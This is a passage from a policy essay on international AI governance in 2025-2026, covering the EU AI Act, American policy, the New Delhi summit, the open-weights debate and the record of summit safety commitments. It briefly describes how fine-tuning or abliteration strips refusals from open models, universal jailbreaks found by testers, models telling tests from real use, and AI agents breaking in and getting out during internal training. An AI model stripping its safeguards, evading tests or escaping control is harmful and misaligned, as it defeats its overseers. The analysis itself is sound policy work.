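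The delay does not touch the rules for frontier developers. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate it, have testers try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 describes in detail how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, so American companies did not all share their government's hostility to European rules. (Signing is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since the Act binds the companies either way.)

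The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission is the closest existing counterpart to an inspectorate above the level of a single state. Unlike most national AI institutes, it has a legal right to examine a frontier model on sale in any of 27 countries. Its power comes from controlling access to a large market, much as in Trager's certification plan. But it cannot inspect a data centre in Texas or Shanghai, and a developer can avoid most of its authority by keeping a model out of Europe.

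In October 2026 the Commission considered the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That view is easier to defend for models on sale than for models in development. The code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers should manage throughout a model's life. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during internal training and evaluation. Lawyers could dispute whether the Commission could have acted before any of the agents got out. A fine afterwards would encourage the company to be more careful, but it wouldn't undo a break-in.

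### The American turn to a national framework

The American government worked towards a single national policy with few duties for developers. In June 2025 it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Action Plan that Vance had promised in Paris came out in July. It mostly concerned removing rules, building data centres and exporting American technology, but it also assigned the renamed centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Safety testing therefore continued under another name and with a narrower purpose, much as it had in Britain.

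With no federal law on frontier models, states began to write their own laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December President Trump signed an executive order calling for a national policy framework. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, and New York enacted rules for frontier developers later that month.

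Supporters of the order argued that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of state rules. Von der Leyen made almost the same argument about 27 sets of national rules in the EU, but she used it to defend common duties for developers, while the White House used it mainly to stop states from imposing any duties.

Without such duties, the administration could still intervene, but only case by case, as in June 2026, when its directive led Anthropic to disable two models. A company that sells a frontier model in Europe can look up in advance what the Commission may demand and the possible penalties for refusing. Anthropic's customers had no comparable warning, and such uncertainty may cost a business that relies on a model as much as regulation would.

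## The New Delhi summit of 2026: India's case for open and shared AI

At the New Delhi summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, governments talked mostly about access, whereas in Paris they had argued about regulation. India was the first developing country to host one of the summits, and it opened the event to the public. Estimates of attendance run from 300,000 to about 600,000. In the main speech, published by PMINDIA as *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that some countries and companies regard AI as a strategic asset and want to develop it in secret, but that India believes AI will benefit the world only if it is shared.

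Modi compared AI with nuclear power, which has proved both destructive and useful. He drew no conclusion about inspectors from the comparison, though OpenAI's Sam Altman called for something like the IAEA at the same summit. Modi wanted AI to be shared, and the risks and benefits of sharing it depend on what people share.

### Four kinds of sharing

The words "open" and "shared" can refer to four different things:

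| What someone shares | What the user gets | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | A finished model to run and modify | No |
| Source code and training data | The means to build a model, or to check how someone built it | No, once others have copies |
| Computing power | Time on somebody else's chips | Yes |
| Public applications | A working tool, or instructions for copying one | Only if it runs on the provider's servers |

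A hospital that downloads only a model's weights can run and adapt the model, but can't find out which texts it learned from. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, therefore expects developers to release the training code too and describe the data in detail, though they don't have to release the data itself. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) argue in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* that even this falls short of a commons, because the people who supply the code and text have no say over how companies use them and get little back. For example, AI companies' crawlers have put so much load on Wikipedia that it now charges for bulk access, though anyone may still reuse its articles for free.

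Modi said in his speech that once developers share code, "millions of young minds" can make it "safer and better". He asked the delegates to develop AI as a "Global Common Good", but did not mention model weights. India had been more specific a year earlier in Paris, when it was one of ten countries that endorsed a charter supporting open models, according to MLex's *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025).

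India mainly proposed that governments share AI applications. Abhishek Singh, who runs the national AI programme, defined the "global AI commons" as "a repository of use cases for AI in key sectors", as quoted in The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*. Jibu Elias, a researcher who has worked with the government, understood the term more broadly, as an argument against letting basic AI capabilities, data and safety norms become the private infrastructure of a few companies. The official definition is much easier to put into practice, partly because it requires nothing of those companies.

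India wants to control data as much as it wants to share it. Modi summed up his policy as MANAV, the Hindi word for human, in which the N stands for national sovereignty. He explained that principle by saying, "Data belongs to those who generate it." A country can publish its code and keep its medical records within its borders, but then nobody abroad can train a model on those records.

India's domestic policy places few demands on developers. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) combines voluntary measures with a "techno-legal" approach, which means building safeguards into the technology itself. It also relies on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and similar services that India already runs on a very large scale. Modi's request for labels on AI-generated content, like nutrition labels on food, fits this approach. The guidelines assign technical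 testing and safety research to an AI Safety Institute. Their seven principles include "innovation over restraint" and another that combines safety with resilience and sustainability, according to The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

### Chips at 65 rupees an hour

India shares computing power mainly with its own citizens. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.1 billion), companies offer chips through a common portal and approved users rent them at a subsidised price. The journalist Akshita Singh reported in *India's AI compute race* in June 2026 that more than 38,000 chips were available at around ₹65 (70 US cents) an hour, well below international rates. Start-ups, small firms, researchers, universities and public agencies can apply.

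By March the mission had approved 190 projects. Government bodies had 78 of them, start-ups and small firms 76, and researchers and students 36, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. In August the total was 237 projects, with 9.3 million chip-hours. The government had also chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models (general models that others can adapt), according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

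The 237 projects received 9.3 million hours in total, though this figure may leave out some large allocations to foundation model developers. The 38,000 chips, running day and night, would supply that many hours in about ten days. An average project gets some 39,000 hours, enough to run 100 chips for just over two weeks. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100-class chips, seven and a half times what all the projects received. The scheme therefore gives many people a modest amount of computing power, which is useful for adapting a model but far too little for training at the frontier.

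India also seems to have more chips on offer than its approved users need. In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the scheme's suppliers were likely to look abroad for customers. The government had announced a target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026, and the published figure in August was still just over 38,000, but adding more chips won't help if the problem is a lack of demand.

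Indian experts disagree about who should get the chips. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that allocating them first come, first served could favour institutions that are good at writing proposals. He would give researchers on safety and on Indian languages a basic allocation with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would concentrate the chips on a few strong teams, because scale matters so much for frontier models. Subbarao's plan would suit India's current users better, since many start-ups only adapt existing open models. Balaji's makes sense if India wants to compete at the frontier.

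Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the mission should spend less on computing subsidies and more on data in the country's many languages, which no foreign company is likely to collect as thoroughly. The subsidies take up more than 40 per cent of the mission's budget, although the price of computing falls every year without India's help. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but that the largest price falls have been in using trained models, and training is still expensive. Sahdev is therefore probably right about start-ups that adapt existing models, but less clearly right about teams that train their own.

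### What governments signed

The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars, each with at least one initiative attached. The full text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses these verbs:

| Pillar | Initiative | What the signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" it |
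| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | "recognize the development of" it |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" it |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note of the development of" it |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling; playbook on training workers | "take note of" both |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" that the principles "would guide us"; "take note of" the playbook |

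In diplomatic language, a government that "takes note" of a document acknowledges that it exists without necessarily approving of it. To "recognize" something expresses slightly more support but creates no greater duty. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Its strongest promise comes at the end, where the signatories "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

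Each pillar also includes a general statement that few governments would dispute. The signatories recognize the importance of making AI resources affordable, removing barriers to research infrastructure, and cooperating to bring AI to more people. On human capital, they encourage international cooperation in training, and on resilience, they "underscore the importance" of energy-efficient systems. On security, they recognize industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

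Although the summit was about open AI, its text says little about openness. It mentions open source once, in reference to applications and with the qualifier "where appropriate", and never mentions model weights. Chandrasekhar and Ávila wanted firm commitments to open-source AI and found none. They warn of "openwashing", in which small countries build up shared code and data in good faith and large AI companies then use them for free in closed products.

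As of 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). EnterpriseAM's *New Delhi Declaration* later reported 89 countries and two organisations. The ministry's list eventually reached 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Several publications have misreported this as 92 countries.

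Far more countries signed in New Delhi than in Paris, where 58 did. The signatories include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, as well as every country that signed at Bletchley except Nigeria and Turkey. Although the summit was held in the name of developing countries, only 12 of Africa's 54 states signed, and South Africa did not.

### What the initiatives offer

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the closest of these documents to Modi's speech. It is a voluntary framework for promoting access to "foundational AI resources", including computing power, data and models, and for supporting local innovation. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter, so fewer than a third of the declaration's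 signatories did so. No government offers chips or money for the charter in the declaration.

The Global AI Impact Commons is further along and already has a public website where officials can look up AI projects from other countries. The Netherlands and Indonesia chaired the working group behind it, according to *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Every entry uses the same format to list a project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool that Indian courtrooms use. African countries with similar courts have begun to try it because it needs few resources and works within a common-law system.

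An official choosing a tool for a court or clinic would find this more useful than a speech about access. Singh and colleagues see two weaknesses in the site. It needs permanent staff and funding to check new entries and update old ones, and they were still asking for both in April 2026. It also collects only successes, so they suggest adding projects that failed or harmed users, which would help governments avoid funding projects that repeat those mistakes.

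The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tests, benchmarks and other tools that anyone can adapt to local conditions. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI. It had planned an "AI Safety Commons", which was also the subject of the keynote at a preparatory meeting listed in CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*. This seems to be the same project under an earlier name, so the word "safety" dropped out on the way to the declaration. In May, South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) listed the framework document for it and called for effective implementation of the summit's outcomes in general. (The South Centre is a policy institute that developing countries run together.)

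The science network is meant to connect research institutions so they can pool their AI capabilities. The other initiatives are mostly guidance, except for the knowledge-sharing platform, which was still in development when governments took note of it.

### Why the United States signed

One week before Modi's speech, the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. At the summit, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States still signed the declaration, which was worded in a way that made signing easy. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the Trump administration may be open to voluntary cooperation even though it opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

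The text also avoids what the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. It does not use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", and it does not mention the UN, whereas the signatories in Paris had backed the UN's panel and dialogue. The drafters had settled this wording by 10 February. A draft from that date, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final text only in small corrections.

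The preamble promises cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", which suited the American sales pitch. Kratsios told the other governments that "strategic autonomy" was a necessity for independent nations, and offered them American technology as the way to get it. His government's American AI Exports Program lets a partner country build its own AI services on American chips, cloud computing and models while keeping sensitive data within its borders. At the summit the administration presented several additions:

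- The National Champions Initiative, which the Commerce Department leads, adds a partner country's own leading AI firms to the export package.
- The US Tech Corps, within the Peace Corps, helps partners put the technology to use.
- American development and export banks, with two aid agencies, help to finance purchases.
- A standards initiative works on AI agents that are secure and compatible with one another.

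India is an attractive market. Altman said 100 million Indians use ChatGPT every week, more than in any other country except the United States. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and counter Chinese AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI impact summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States would have found it awkward to refuse to sign India's declaration that same week, and it gave up nothing by signing.

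### How much sovereignty a country can buy

If AI sovereignty means running and governing the AI a country depends on without another state's permission, the American package supplies only part of it. The buyer decides where its data is stored, but the United States can still stop selling the chips, and an American developer can still switch off a model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a government directive.

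A report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, argues that most countries cannot realistically build everything from chips to applications themselves. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies the foreign suppliers it relies on, uses several of them, and insists on standards that let it switch. Brookings cites India as a good example because it builds services in its 22 official languages on existing public systems.

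India still depends heavily on other countries for hardware. Its ministry notes that advanced GPUs come mainly from one country. The chip factory that Tata is building in Gujarat will make circuits of 28 to 110 nanometres, several generations behind those in AI processors. In the Carnegie India collection, Konark Bhandari proposes that India become good at other steps, such as packaging and testing processors, so that foreign suppliers need India too. This is probably a better plan than copying the whole industry, though it would take years to give India much influence.

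Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment around the summit, much of it for data centres. Data centres give India jobs and some legal control over the machines on its soil, but they also use a lot of water. Adarsh Ranjan, another contributor to the collection, estimates that they use 25.5 million litres a year for each megawatt. At that rate, the one-gigawatt centre that Tata Consultancy Services plans with OpenAI would need 25.5 billion litres a year, about as much as half a million people use at home at 140 litres a day each. Most of India's data centres are in cities that are already short of water.

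Trade agreements may matter more for sovereignty than the declaration does, because they give exporters binding terms, whereas the charter for countries that wanted access is voluntary. Chandrasekhar and Ávila point out that recent agreements, including the one between the United States and India, require governments to let data flow freely and to protect trade secrets more strictly, but contain no real commitments to transfer technology.

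### The argument for releasing weights

Modi's speech stopped at open code. People who share his concerns often go further and defend open-weight models, roughly as follows:

1. If a few companies and states control AI, everyone else is at their mercy.
2. Access to AI drives development, and poorer countries need it most.
3. A system becomes safer when many people can inspect it.
4. So developers should release capable models openly, including the weights.

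Good evidence supports the first premise. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries, with nearly half of those regions in the United States and China. The United States alone has about three-quarters of the world's large-cluster GPU performance. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens in Washington or Beijing. But it still depends on a few companies for the next version, so open weights protect it better against being cut off than against falling behind.

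The second premise is plausible, but it supports cheap access more than openness. Every week, 100 million Indians use ChatGPT without having its weights. Open weights matter most where records must stay on site, where the internet connection is poor, or where somebody has to adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected. Smaller models can do this work on ordinary servers, and they may be the only option many countries can afford.

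Ordinary software benefits when many people can inspect it. A programmer reads the code, finds a flaw and publishes a repair, and users install it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. Outsiders can still test an open model more thoroughly than a closed one, and a researcher in Chennai may find failures in Tamil that the developer would never have looked for. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and someone who wants the dangerous version will keep it.

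### The safety objection

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and other people can train the model a little further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. In experiments that Gomes cites, ten such examples were enough, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen could remove safeguards within minutes.

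Gomes replies that the same attack worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose developer let customers train it further. This is true, and a reason to control that service as well. But open models are still harder to control, because only the developer of a closed model can screen the training examples and close the customer's account.

He claims that restrictions drive people to smuggled chips and unsupervised services. As evidence, he cites a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025, and a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show that people get around bans, but neither concerns a limit on publishing model weights, and a developer who never publishes them leaves much less to smuggle.

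The urgency of the objection depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. They still trailed in 2026, by a margin that varies from test to test. Gomes points to Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from February 2026 that includes small versions for local machines and has official setup instructions. This shows how easily people can now run open models, but it is little evidence of how capable those models are. If the gap were one year, then by July 2027 anyone could download a model as good at breaking into systems as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026, and remove its safeguards.

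A gap of that length would give companies time to repair the weaknesses such a model could exploit. It would help less against biological misuse, where defences such as new vaccines take longer. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for models well behind the frontier, whose abilities testers already know. These are also the models that most hospitals, courts and schools in poorer countries could afford to run.

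### Whether access displaced safety

Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India counted references to AI safety in the summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi text also omits the word "risk". Its paragraph on "secure and trusted AI" presents trust mainly as a way to get more benefit from AI. At Bletchley, governments had acknowledged that an AI system might escape human control, but the New Delhi text contains no such acknowledgment. Brookings thought the event resembled a trade show more than a policy conference.

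India says it never gave up on safety. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, said that once countries harness the benefits of AI, they "must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The government can also cite its new safety institute and the planned collection of testing tools. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and other sessions covered testing and company disclosures.

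Many of the dangers that concern India are also safety problems. Modi warned about deepfakes and asked for AI that is safe for children. A medical chatbot that gives bad advice in Hindi can hurt people now, and its developer might miss the problem by testing only in English. Better tools for local testing would help, but they would not stop someone from downloading a frontier model and removing its safeguards. Modi offered only confidence about that danger. He said some people see fear in AI and others see "fortune in AI", and he placed India in the second group.

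The South Centre argues, conversely, that AI governance had until then pushed aside the priorities of developing countries. It has a point, since nobody in Nairobi or Dhaka had much influence on what the Bletchley summit counted as a risk. But an AI-assisted epidemic or a large cyberattack would hurt people in those cities as much as anyone, and they would probably have fewer doctors and security engineers to help them, so they also have a strong interest in frontier safety.

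An institution like CERN that audited AI models independently for the whole world could serve both aims, and Bharadwaj suggests that Switzerland, the next host, could open talks on creating one. Such audits are expensive, and mostly large companies and a few state institutes can carry them out. A shared laboratory would let a country without its own institute find out what a model can do before its hospitals use it. The laboratory could examine open-weight models without permission, but for closed ones it would need the developers' consent or a law requiring them to give access.

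## What the declarations have achieved on safety commitments

Nobody can take a government to court for breaking a summit declaration. The only way to judge one is to look at what governments and companies did afterwards, and five questions help:

- Was the promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether somebody had kept it?
- Did it have a deadline?
- Did the signatories deliver anything?
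- Did anyone outside check what they delivered?
- Did developers behave differently as a result?

The last question matters most and is the hardest to answer, because a company may do what it promised for reasons of its own.

| | Specific? | Deadline? | Delivered? | Checked from outside? | Conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Partly: a scientific report, government testing of new models | None for testing | Yes: the report, state institutes, some testing | Partly, by the institutes | Yes, some developers let institutes test before release |
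| Seoul, 2024 | Yes for companies, less so for governments | Yes, the Paris summit | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks; governments agreed on no thresholds | Only by private groups | Somewhat |
| Paris, 2025 | No | No | No new safety promise to deliver | No | Not visibly |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Partly: data on use, tests in more languages | None on safety | Some companies already did both | No | Not visibly |
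| Paris Call, 2026 | Partly: disclosure, shutdown mechanisms | No | Too early to tell | No | Too early to tell |

Seoul comes out best on the first two questions, and the date probably did much of the work.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They worried about deliberate misuse and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*. In other words, a model might do things its developers did not want and could not stop. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write policies to match, though each country could choose its own. They said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but did not specify which test results should stop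 a release.

The practical results came from agreements made the following day. Governments commissioned a scientific report from a team under Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments agreed with companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that states should help test new models before release. This agreement had little effect at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies still hadn't given the British institute pre-release access to their models. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

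### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, as the Seoul summit opened. They included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China, and Samsung and Naver of South Korea. Four more joined later, among them the chip designer Nvidia. The signatories made eight promises:

1. Assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
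2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and check whether a model has crossed them.
3. Explain how the company will keep risks below the thresholds.
4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
6. Give people inside the company clear responsibility for it, with enough resources.
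7. Tell the public how it is keeping these promises, except where that would increase the risk or give away too many commercial secrets. Share more with trusted parties, such as its home government.
8. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, if they do.

To show that they were doing this, the companies also agreed to each publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit, less than nine months later. Such a framework explains which risks a developer tests for, what level of risk leads it to act, and what it then does.

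The fourth promise is the strongest in any of the summit texts, since it could keep a model from being built at all. But each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose one company will stop if a model can guide a biology student through making a known virus, and another will stop only if the model can design a new virus without human help. If a model can do the first but not the second, the second company can sell it while the first has to stop, and both have kept the promise. Common thresholds would have closed this gap, but the governments that promised in Seoul to work on them did not produce any for the Paris summit.

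### How many kept the deadline, and how well

METR, an AI evaluation group, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two were Nvidia and Magic. Mistral and Zhipu were not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on the first day of the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months, and published it after six.

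Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only four days, so the summit's commitments can have prompted at most nine frameworks. Three of those nine came from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published within about a week of one another in February 2025, and the deadline seems to be the only plausible explanation for that timing.

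The French hosts did not mark the deadline. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that companies presented their frameworks away from the main venue, at sessions that participants had hastily arranged in Paris hotels. OpenAI said it was proud to "showcase our ongoing commitment to safety, transparency and accountability" at the summit, but no official body was responsible for checking such claims, so private groups did it.

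Lily Stelling and three co-authors, from the French research group SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks in a paper of December 2025. They used 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52 per cent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by borrowing from one another, but almost half of the marks were for things that none of them had fully done.

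Two of the most common gaps concern promises the companies made in Seoul. Most frameworks don't quantify how much risk the company will tolerate, and most don't specify the capabilities at which it would pause development.

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its December 2025 index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, each with a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to control much more capable future systems.

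Both groups want stricter rules and chose demanding standards. Nuclear operators have had decades to learn to estimate the chance of an accident, so an AI company that scores 35 per cent on a similar scale is not necessarily reckless. A company could also write an excellent framework and ignore it. Still, the two criteria behind those gaps come more or less directly from the Seoul text, so on these points the researchers asked only for what the companies had signed.

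### Frameworks that changed afterwards

A company can rewrite its own framework. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, adding that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the risk had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro the month before and took several weeks to publish detailed safety information about it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the transparency promise it made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The dispute was left unresolved because the commitments set no deadline for publishing such information and give no one the authority to settle disagreements.

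The biggest change came from Anthropic, which had been the first company to publish a framework of this kind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In return, the company promised to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap setting out its plans.

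Anthropic's objection to pausing alone is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the fourth Seoul promise, which makes no exception for competition. If other developers adopt a similar condition and pause only when they are well ahead, neither of two level developers will pause, even if both would prefer that both did. The Seoul commitments could have helped with this problem if each company had believed the others would keep them.

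The new policy gives outsiders more information but commits the company to less. It may still be a more honest account of what the company would do, since an unconditional pledge doesn't protect anyone if the company would abandon it under pressure.

### The Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is probably the summits' most solid product. Bengio's team presented an interim version in Seoul and published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed, followed in February 2026, in time for New Delhi. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well the safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations.

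The International AI Safety Report came out on time for each summit, while most of the signatories did not deliver on time. Two shorter updates were added in late 2025 because a yearly report on AI is soon out of date. The 2026 edition warned that models were becoming better at telling a test from real use.

Governments can now read about the same evidence in one report, which does not oblige them to act on it. TIME reported that the United States declined to back the second edition after supporting the first.

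### The institutes and their network

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed. *The Paris Summit*, a paper from the Brussels think tank EPC, calls their creation "particularly significant". Strictly speaking, the institutes can't regulate anyone, but they advise the governments that write the rules.

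In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare methods. In one exercise they tested models in several languages, and in another they tested AI agents. This technical work is slow, but an international agency would need it, because a test result from Tokyo is of little use in London if the two institutes measured different things. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

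The British institute offers the best evidence that outside testing changes what companies do. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested. But for two models released six months apart, experts needed about ten minutes to find one that worked for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, because developers learn from each round of testing where their safeguards are weak, though the companies were also working on the problem themselves.

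All of this depends on the consent of the developer and, it turned out, of the developer's government. The American government blocked the British institute's early access in 2026 and lifted the block only in October. During the block, the institute, though capable and well funded, couldn't do the most important part of its job, which is finding problems before release.

The block fits a wider pattern. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists the restrictions on two Anthropic models and OpenAI's acceptance of a government-supervised rollout for GPT-5.6. She argues that such events challenge the companies' claim to be building AI for all humanity. An international agency built out of the institutes would not give China, or even Britain, much assurance if the US government could cut off its access.

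### Two promises in New Delhi

At the New Delhi summit, leading foreign AI developers and several Indian ones made two new voluntary commitments, separate from the declaration that governments signed. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings, above all for developing countries.

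Both are useful, because a labour ministry can plan training better if it knows which tasks people hand over to chatbots, and testing in local languages can reveal safety problems that English tests miss.

Neither New Delhi promise limits a dangerous capability. To do that, a promise has to identify the capability, set a threshold, and commit the company to act when a model reaches it, as the Seoul commitments tried to do. Data on use arrives only after people have started using the model. A multilingual test may show that a model will help build a biological weapon when asked in Tamil, but the company has not promised to act on the result, so it could keep both promises and still release the model.

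The promises also required little that was new. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use its models since February 2025. OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025 and a set of test questions in Indian languages that November.

### The Paris Call

By November 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, governments had returned to safety. On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty people, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

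The two published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero and SaferAI, which had graded the frameworks. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but omits the civil society groups and the Japanese company Sakana AI. The extra governments probably signed late, as the text remained open for endorsement, but nobody has explained why Sakana is missing.

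The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Britain's signature is more surprising, because it had refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement and had not joined the Norwegian and Finnish appeal in September.

The signatories have committed to setting up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape control. They have also committed to publishing their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and collecting them in a public repository. If they do, the government of Sierra Leone, for example, could compare two models without testing either.

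The second area is responsibility, where the commitments vary considerably in strength. Developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". They also commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is the most valuable promise in the Paris Call, since it covers the period before release, which the AI Act mostly leaves out. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It must also be consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that currently allows no outside evaluators could argue that it may continue to refuse them.

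Developers only "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The text mentions abliteration, a technique that finds and deletes the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusing. The signatories want to address this without losing the benefits of open models, but they do not say how. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, was one of the companies that signed.

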